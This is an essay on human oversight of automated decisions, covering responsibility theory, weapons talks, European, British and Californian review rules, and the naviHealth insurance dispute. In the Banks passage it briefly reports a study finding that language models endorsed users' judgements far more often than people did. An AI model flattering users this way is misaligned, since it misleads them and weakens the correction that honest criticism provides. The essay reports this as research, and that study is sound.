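Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to identify a best choice. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better than the other, but they don't seem equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should settle the choice, and usually it wouldn't.

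This affects tracking because a system has to weigh reasons before it can respond to them. Software can give every reason a number and calculate which option scores highest, but the reasons may have no common measure. Kozlovski considers an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. The officer could negotiate with the mutineers or punish them, and more information or computing power might not show that either option was better.

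It also affects tracing. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, and explains that the first is younger. The doctor still can't justify the choice to the second patient, who may have young children. To do so, the doctor would need to know how the system weighed age against everything else, and why. Kozlovski thinks a simple explanation may be enough to rule out clearly bad reasons, such as race, but not enough for a doctor to answer for the decision or regard the values behind it as her own.

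Kozlovski mentions several possible responses. Designers could define the better option more precisely, although their choice of definition may be arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a person can commit herself to one option and so create a new reason for it. Others would have the software make no recommendation, which would make it less useful if such cases are common. Kozlovski leaves the choice among these responses to later work.

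The hospital case doesn't raise this problem, because the regulations settle it once the agency knows the facts. But if two ill claimants needed the last place in a home-care programme, an official might know everything relevant and still have to choose. She would then contribute by making a decision and answering for it to the person she turned down. Tracking might require only that the system never choose an option that the reasons rule out, and that it leave the choice among the rest to her.

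### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers can build. They propose four properties:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where it can work and also where it ought to. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but people ought not to use it as one.
2. People and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. In the agency, "no reply" might mean to the software that no form has arrived, while the reviewer takes it to mean that the claimant refuses to cooperate.
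3. The relevant people have the ability and authority to control the system. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
4. The system's actions have explicit links to human decisions. People know their moral responsibility when they make a decision, and others can later find the decisions that led to an outcome.

The properties came from group discussions among engineers, philosophers and designers, who illustrated them with automated cars and the hiring software. They are reasonable proposals, but the illustrations don't test whether systems with these properties make better decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the limits of the moral domain to remain unclear, because people disagree about values and can't easily quantify them. Their fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition because it requires explicit records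 of decisions about design and use.

The third property matters most for a reviewer. She may have full authority to reject a recommendation, but if she has three minutes and sees only the file, she lacks the ability to discover a hospital stay that isn't recorded there. On this account, she shouldn't be responsible for missing it.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, such a reviewer may get the blame anyway, a danger Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

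One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator lamp led operators to believe it had closed. The lamp showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open. The reactor partly melted, and much of the blame fell on the operators.

As worded, the tracing condition doesn't rule out a moral crumple zone. An experienced reviewer may know that her files omit hospital stays and that people will blame her for the resulting mistakes. She then meets both (a) and (b), even if she can do nothing about the omission. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want more, because they say that tracing needs people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. Kozlovski likewise denies that arbitrarily making a self-driving car's safety driver responsible achieves tracing. The condition would be clearer if it included the power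 to act, as the third design property does. If a reviewer could do her job perfectly and still stop a hospital patient's benefit, most of the blame belongs to those who designed the job.

### When the system shapes the reviewer

More time and authority might not be enough if working with the system has changed how the reviewer thinks. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that people wrongly picture a weapon as a tool that leaves its user's judgement unchanged. She discusses ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles. Its software searches sensor data and gives soldiers a list of "objects of interest". The aim is to help them acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could manually. A soldier still decides whether to fire, but on objects the software has already picked out.

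Schwarz argues that speed encourages automatic reasoning, which tends to suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence. Automation bias makes this worse. She also relies on Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that the mechanism behind a decision must be the person's own. If a system has shaped an operator's reasoning to suit the way it processes data, the operator may approve a decision without having the kind of control the theory requires.

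The same could happen in the benefits office. A reviewer who confirms 200 recommendations a day under the heading "non-compliance" may come to see every claimant's silence as a refusal. Giving her a telephone to call claimants won't help if it no longer occurs to her that they might be ill.

But forms, training and colleagues also shape people's judgement. A doctor's diagnosis is still her own even though medical school taught her what to look for. The test seems to be whether the influence makes her more or less responsive to good reasons. In the Colorado child-protection trial, seeing a score may have helped workers consider a new allegation in light of the family's history. Schwarz's argument is a serious warning about fast systems that select what people see, but it doesn't show that every system weakens judgement in this way.

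### The weapons talks at the end of 2026

Governments often use the idea of human control without such detailed conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a Human Rights Watch survey in which Denmark said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. According to the survey, nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by November 2015. Agreement that humans should keep control has not led to binding rules.

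The states that extended the UN talks until 2028 also left open the legal form of any result. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate one. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one state can block a deal, according to an Associated Press report.

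The philosophical theory doesn't settle whether a person must decide on each attack. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, considers this essential, while Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they launch a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't always require an operator at the moment of attack. But in 2018 they thought an autonomous weapon attacking without supervision in an unstructured environment would fail the tracking condition. They also doubted commanders could meet the tracing condition, because a commander would have to judge, among other things, whether civilians might be present, whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether anyone could switch the weapon off in time.

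The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The theory gives some support to the ban on unpredictable weapons, because a commander who can't foresee what a weapon may do can't meet the first requirement of tracing. It offers less direct support for banning every weapon that targets people, since a predictable one might meet both conditions.

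## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Governments have yet to agree on binding rules for human control of weapons, but laws on personal data and AI already set conditions for human review of decisions about loans, jobs and benefits. Most of these conditions concern whether the reviewer understands the system and has the authority to overrule it. Neither would have helped the disability claimant who was in hospital after a stroke when her letter arrived. Her reviewer had the power to reject the recommendation and may have understood the software, but the file didn't mention the stroke.

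It would have helped her if the law had required the reviewer to have or seek information beyond the score. Reading the file is not always enough. If the software used the same file, the reviewer may notice a misplaced comma in someone's income, but will learn of a hospital stay the file omits only by looking elsewhere or hearing from someone who knows.

### Article 22 and token reviewers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the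 person may ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

If a person plays a real part in a decision before it is made, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. This gives organisations a reason to appoint a reviewer who does very little. Under the EU regulators' guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

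The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), thinks "all the relevant data" can mean more than the model's own inputs. In its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), AP also counts anything extra that the affected person may provide. It advises organisations to check whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. AP warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to decide which facts matter.

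In one of AP's examples, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, an address field is empty because the person has a protected address. Reviewers may sometimes have to contact the person for an explanation. But AP doesn't want them to collect whatever they like, because data protection law limits what an organisation may gather and a request for more information can be a burden.

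On this reading, a benefits agency that allowed its reviewer to consider only the file would risk a finding that its decisions were solely automated. The draft is advice rather than law, and it does not require a telephone call to every claimant who doesn't reply. In one of its examples, more information would achieve little because an intermediary that handles insurance claims instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

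### When the score amounts to the decision

Sometimes one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and said that the lenders made the decisions.

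In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on the score. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan almost every time an applicant had a low score. The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection. Applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that understood the score could deny having made a decision.

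A bank therefore can't take a score outside Article 22 just by having a clerk sign the refusal. The court didn't specify how heavily the bank must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply, and refusal rates alone may not show how heavily it does. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At one, clerks study each applicant's income and savings and conclude that 95 can't afford the loan. At the other, clerks refuse everyone with a low score except five of the manager's friends. To tell the banks apart, a court would have to ask whether the clerks would have decided differently if the score had been higher and everything else the same.

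The EDPS gives similar advice about systems that only make recommendations. If operators rely on them heavily, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and arrange its oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law.

### Uber's drivers

Dutch courts have looked more closely at what reviewers do, in a case against Uber, which has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. A group of mainly British drivers sued after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had investigated the cases manually, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and the drivers had not had a proper chance to give their side.

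Drivers may well know things that the app's data leaves out. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, mentions that Uber's systems flagged some drivers on suspicion of making needless detours to raise the fare. A driver who took a detour because the police had closed a road could explain that in a sentence.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator, AP, fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. Uber is appealing. According to Newsbeast, it denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers across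 Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

The fine is a strong warning against having no reviewer, but it gives little guidance on what a reviewer must know. The 2023 judgment is more useful on that point, because Uber had reviewers in those cases and the court still wasn't satisfied.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a more detailed list of what an overseer should be able to do. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, welfare and the courts. The company that provides the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

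- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
- stop the system.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

These requirements all concern the reviewer's knowledge of the system and her power over it. She could meet them all and still stop the hospital patient's benefit. If she understood the system's limits well, she would know that its files omit hospital stays, but Article 14 doesn't oblige her to find out who is in hospital. Article 14's strictest rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions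 for policing and border control. This protects against one person's carelessness, but it may not help if both people rely on the same blurred photograph.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

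The July amendment did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, but the European Commission had separately proposed in November 2025 to reword the article as a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. Under the new wording, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

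### Safeguards after the decision in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old article generally prohibited solely automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, and that the new ones are more permissive and rely on safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

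Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted guidance on how to do this. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organisations to give the reviewer all the data the system used and to require her to consider any further evidence the person sends. A claimant who had been in hospital, for example, could send a discharge letter, giving the reviewer information the software didn't have. This is the clearest way to introduce new information in any of the European rules, but it is available only after the decision. The organisation has a month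 to act on a challenge and can take two more if the case is complex, so a claimant could be without a benefit for three months.

The ICO also points out that spot checks don't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person doesn't start them. This is a reasonable reading, since the right belongs to the individual. But an agency still needs spot checks to find mistakes that nobody complains about.

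The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for stronger rules. According to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, British law mostly places responsibility for AI on the organisations that use it rather than those that design it. A reviewer may therefore be held responsible even when a software company has designed her screen to show very little information.

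Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) quotes the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" isn't enough. The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers must be able to act on their view in the time they have. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

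### California and other relevant information

California's rules on automated decision-making technology come closest to including outside information in the definition of review. They apply to businesses, not public agencies, and cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Businesses that already use the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

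The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business isn't covered if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A letting agent who looks only at a tenant's score wouldn't meet the second condition if the tenant's references were also relevant. The rules are less clear about whether the agent must ask for references that nobody has sent.

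If no such person takes part, the business must generally notify people beforehand and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who considers what they send in and can overturn the decision. So California, like Britain, relies partly on the affected person to supply information the system lacks.

| Law or guidance | Knowledge of the system | Authority | Time | Information beyond the model's inputs |
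|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and EU guidelines | Competence to change the decision | Required | No minimum | All relevant data, which may include more |
| Draft by AP | Training and competence | Room to go against the algorithm | Workload and timing matter | Reviewers should be able to get it where needed |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Set out in detail | Required | No minimum | No express duty |
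| UK Articles 22A to 22D and draft by ICO | Training in limits and risks | Power to alter the decision | A month to act on a challenge | Evidence from the person |
| California's rules | Ability to interpret the output | Required | No minimum | Any other relevant information |
| Advice by EDPS | A clear rationale for each output | Practical freedom to disagree | Enough to react | Unclear cases should go to a person |

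None of these rules sets a minimum time per case. A reviewer who is allowed to telephone claimants may never do so if the target is three minutes per case.

### Green's criticism

The researcher Ben Green thinks that laws of this kind rest on an assumption nobody has checked. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be meaningful. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggested that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's advice.

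Green argues that restricting solely automated decisions protects few people. In courts and child protection, where algorithms have caused the most controversy, a human usually makes the final decision already, so the restriction rarely applies. Elsewhere an agency can avoid it by adding somebody to approve the output. A right to human intervention afterwards requires the injured person to complain, and many people lack the knowledge or means to do so. Even those who succeed may have suffered the harm for months by then.

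Green argues that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so giving them real discretion doesn't solve the problem. They follow poor recommendations, reject good ones and sometimes introduce racial bias into decisions. Meaningful oversight requires people to recognize an algorithm's mistakes, and a legal duty to provide it won't make them better at doing so.

His other objection is that human oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court knew the tool was imperfect but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. The county around Pittsburgh likewise defended its child-protection score by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their judgement. If discretion doesn't catch the errors, such assurances create a false sense of security.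 They also let agencies and software companies blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

Later evidence weakens Green's claim that human oversight is generally ineffective. Child-protection teams in the Colorado trial seem to have made good use of a score they were free to reject, although most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have done. Whether people can oversee a system evidently depends on the task and on what else they know. This variation supports Green's complaint about legislators, because the statutes described here don't expressly require evidence that a particular group of reviewers improves a particular kind of decision.

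### Proof before adoption

Green doesn't want governments to remove the reviewers and let the algorithms decide, nor does he want to ban algorithms. He proposes a process with two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It provides evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer.
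2. The agency publishes its explanation, and the public reviews it through a democratic process. The agency may not use the algorithm until it has received approval.

This would put the burden of proof on the agency before anyone loses a benefit. It would also make senior officials responsible for the arrangement as a whole, instead of leaving a reviewer responsible for each mistake.

The evidence could be hard to get, because a laboratory test with invented cases may not show how tired officials behave in a busy office. Green's rule would need to allow limited trials like the one in Colorado. An agency's existing way of deciding may also be poor. If the agency needs evidence only for the algorithm, people could be stuck with a worse method while it gathers that evidence.

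The choice of evidence matters as much as the amount. The benefits agency could truthfully report that 98% of its decisions were correct, without mentioning the 20 hospital patients whose payments it had wrongly stopped.

### Review for the sake of contest and accountability

Defenders of human review can accept much of this and still argue that review has purposes other than catching errors. Crick summarises an argument by Crootof and others (2023) that people can have many roles in an automated system, such as justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it, slowing the process down or dealing with the people it affects. A reviewer who is no better than the software at predicting who will repay a loan may still do some of these jobs well.

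The reply is strongest where someone contests a decision. Most of Green's evidence is about people who must judge for themselves whether an algorithm's advice is wrong, but a person who appeals tells the reviewer what is wrong and may bring proof. Suppose 12 of the 20 hospital patients send in discharge letters and the reviewer restores their payments. The share of correct decisions rises only from 98% to 99.2%, but 12 ill people get their money back, and the reviewer needed no special insight to help them.

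The other eight are the people Green worries about. They may be too ill to write, or may not know that they can. Some people don't know there is anything to contest. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports the parliamentary committee's concern that AI may play a role in an important decision without the affected person's knowledge. Appeals also work less well when nobody can document the excuse, for example when a claimant can't read and her daughter was away.

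A person who contests a decision needs to know what it was based on to see which fact is wrong or missing. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that such a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

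A named reviewer supports accountability by giving the claimant someone to question, and the ICO wants organisations to record how each review was done. But Green objects to holding a reviewer responsible for the result when she can't change the software or her own workload. She can fairly answer for whether she read the discharge letter, while the agency's managers should answer for why its system keeps stopping payments to people in hospital.

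Appeals can help hold those managers to account. If reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them, the ICO advises organisations to look for a fault in the system. A low number of successful appeals is harder to interpret, since the decisions may be good or the reviewers may reject appeals regardless of merit.

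## Working arrangements that keep human knowledge in the decision or shut it out

A manager can mark a reviewer down for using the training and authority that the law requires her to have. Her employer also decides how much time she gets, what she sees first and what happens when she disagrees. In a long dispute over American health insurance, staff who knew the patients say that such choices kept their knowledge out of the decisions.

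### Thirty patients and five spare days

Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. The plans often pay for a nursing home stay after a patient leaves hospital. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays with an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients, and predicts how long the patient will stay.

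Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in a series that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. They obtained internal documents that set targets for case managers, the nurses and therapists who follow patients through their stay. A case manager had to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. The target applied to the combined days of all her patients, so one patient could stay longer if others left early.

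Suppose she has 30 patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each, a total of 510 days. A 3% margin gives her about 15 extra days, and a 1% margin about five. A nursing-home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose stay nH Predict put at 13.2 days, but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for 16 days beyond that. One patient like that would use up her whole margin in either year.

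She could also miss the target through bad luck, even if the predictions were right on average. If the days each patient needs vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 8 days, the total for 30 patients varies with a standard deviation of 8 × √30, or about 44 days. A case manager who gave every patient exactly the care they needed would miss the 3% target about 36% of the time and the 1% target about 45% of the time.

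Former case managers told Ross and Herman that supervisors focused on this number. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, which included the target and paperwork deadlines. A naviHealth spokesperson replied that the target used company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Chance would matter much less in a company-wide total, so it matters a lot whose account of the target is right.

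UnitedHealth Group answers more fully in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by patients and their families. The company says that case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve a longer stay, but only physicians may deny one. It says the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, which it describes as a tool that helps plan discharge and choose the date of the next review.

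No court has decided which account is correct. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (2025), the judge let the families sue for breach of contract because the company had promised that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. At that stage he had to treat the families' allegations as true. In March 2026, the District Court's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over records of how it evaluates, pays and disciplines coordinators and medical directors. It left for later whether nH Predict determines coverage. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), expert reports and motions on class certification were still to come in August.

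The March order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its algorithm, so the rate alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from the algorithm.

The best-known number in the dispute is weaker evidence. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports the families' claims that the algorithm has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that the families say were reversed. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.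 This is the selective labels problem again, since only appealed denials are reviewed.

### The person who knows the patient and the person who decides

At naviHealth, case managers spoke to patients and families, but the physicians, who had the power to deny payment, worked from files. The company has about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors. In 2021, according to Ross and Herman, staff complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations for longer stays. Some of the disputed cases involved patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later said that the company had not known of such complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document.

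If the staff's account is correct, the missing fact was already in the file but did not get from one employee to another in the same company. Having the physician meet every patient could help, but a meeting can also make a decision worse. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked students to predict other students' grades from their earlier grades, with or without an interview. The students predicted less accurately with the interview. In one version, the interviewees chose their answers by a random rule, and the interviewers felt just as confident in their impressions.

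It seems better to have the person who meets the patient write down specific facts that bear on the decision, such as whether he can climb his own stairs and who would give him his medicine at home. The person who decides should then have to respond to each fact in writing. Nobody appears to have tested this for nursing-home stays. This proposal rests on the two findings that contact yields facts which files omit and that general impressions from contact mislead people.

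Collecting such facts takes time. One case manager had 27 patients when Ross and Herman visited, and had recently had 40. With 40 patients, a 40-hour week allows one hour for each, including records, meetings and calls to the family. At Cigna, another insurer, doctors used an automated system to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, according to a ProPublica investigation cited by CBS News. ProPublica found that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, too little time for a doctor to have opened the file. Cigna has defended the system as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures.

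Experiments support giving people more time to decide, at least in cases where the AI system is unsure. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that extra time made participants less likely to stick to the system's wrong suggestions, and that saving the time for those cases gave the best results.

### Judging before seeing the score

Someone who sees a score first tends to start from it and adjust. An agency can prevent this by making reviewers record their own view before the score appears. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI system. Those who had to give their own reading first were less likely to agree with the system, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, and they took no longer to do the work.

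Judging first therefore protects the reviewer's mistakes as well as her knowledge, so it makes most sense where there is evidence that she knows something useful. It also leaves a written record of her unaided judgement, which an agency needs to find out whether she adds anything to the score.

At naviHealth, the prediction came first for nearly everyone. In a training document, the company told case managers to discuss the likely discharge date with patients on the first visit, so that a later denial would not surprise them. Gloria Bent, whose husband was recovering from brain surgery, said naviHealth phoned her with his discharge date before the nursing home had evaluated him. The company said its policy is to run the tool after the evaluation.

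Reviewers also need to know which facts the model has already used. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, had people forecast product demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they had valuable information it lacked. Telling them which facts the algorithm used cut their errors by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked.

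Holstein and colleagues (2023) got a less encouraging result in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*. They prompted people to think about relevant facts that were not among a model's inputs. This changed how people used the predictions but did not reliably make people more accurate. A list of the model's inputs takes almost no effort to provide, so the mixed evidence is still reason enough to provide one.

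According to a naviHealth training document, if a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, case managers were to reply that the prediction was already based on a comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the purpose was to draw out evidence from the nursing home. The question is a good one if the reviewer has time to listen and permission to act on the answer, but a convincing answer was a problem for a case manager with five spare days.

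### Colleagues, managers and designers

Extra paperwork can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with a score, even when their jobs aren't at risk. If an agency asks for a written reason only when a reviewer departs from the score, agreeing is the quickest way to finish. The agency could remove this bias by asking for a short reason either way, or by auditing the same share of agreements as overrides. It should not reward reviewers just for overriding the score, since most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have.

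A team can protect a dissenter and bring in more facts. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. If all three defer to the same score, they make the same mistakes, and the vote is no more accurate than the score. The Colorado child-protection teams made good use of a score, but their trial did not compare teams with individuals, so it is uncertain whether meeting as a team helped.

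Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends largely on a reviewer's relationships with the system's other users, its developers and the people it affects. Banks draws on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who found in fields such as radiology, policing and law that expertise develops through dealings with other people. Most research instead treats expertise as something a professional owns and applies to the system's output.

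She expects AI systems to weaken the first of these. A precise-looking score or a fluent answer can make asking a colleague seem unnecessary. She cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. A professional used to such agreement may tolerate less criticism from colleagues, although the study doesn't show that this happens in hospitals or courts.

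Banks's account explains the role of relationships, which lists of a reviewer's skills leave out, but good relationships are not enough if reviewers lack the power to use what they learn. naviHealth's case managers said they talked regularly with patients, families and nursing-home staff, and learned a great deal from them. Their managers would not let them use that knowledge. Close colleagues can also share a mistake, and working together then makes them more confident in it.

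Reviewers' relationship with developers determines whether their reasons for overriding a model are used to change it. Pakarinen and Huising describe professionals who work with technologists to curate and patch datasets and monitor models. A benefits agency could start by sorting overrides by cause. If reviewers keep restoring payments to people in hospital, the designers should add a check for hospital stays. If a fact is on file but the model gives it the wrong weight, they should retrain the model. If the rule itself produced a result nobody intended, whoever writes the rules should deal with it.

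The designers shouldn't simply train the model to copy overrides, because it would copy the bad ones too. They also need to check some cases where nobody intervened, since a reviewer can't explain an error she missed.

naviHealth's managers did ask for reasons. When a patient appealed and stayed longer, former employees said, managers wanted to know what had gone wrong. But they were asking what staff could have done to get the patient out by the predicted date, so the answers went towards correcting the staff. There is no sign in these accounts that anybody used them to correct the prediction.

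### Models that hand over some cases

Designers can also decide in advance where human judgement enters. In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), a model either decides a case or passes it to a person, and it learns which to do from past cases. If asking a person costs c, measured in the same units as an error, the model should pass on a case with record x when

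P(person wrong | x) + c < P(model wrong | x).

This differs from passing on every case about which the model is unsure. Suppose asking costs 5 points.

| Kind of case | Model wrong | Person wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to both | 2% | 4% | Model |
| Hard for both | 30% | 35% | Model |
| Easier for the person | 10% | 3% | Person |

If a model passed cases to a person whenever its confidence was low, she would get the hard cases, where she does worse, and the model would decide the cases where she would have helped.

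Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested such a system on past British breast-screening cases. Compared with the usual reading by two doctors, it produced 25% fewer false alarms for the same number of missed cancers, and cut the doctors' workload by 66%. The doctors had read those images before anyone selected cases for them. They might read differently if they received only the cases that a machine had passed on.

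Deferral also depends on what is in the record. A model could learn that reviewers with telephones do well on disability claimants who don't reply, and send those reviewers all 1,000 such cases, but it could not pick out the 20 claimants who are in hospital.

### The reviewer's judgement as one more input

An agency can put the reviewer's judgement into the model instead of letting her overrule the score. She rates the case before seeing any prediction, and a formula combines her rating with the recorded facts. Past outcomes determine how much weight the rating gets, which avoids the radiologists' problem of counting the same evidence twice. The idea goes back at least to 1966, when Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies in *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* and concluded that people were useful for gathering information and that formulas were better at combining it.

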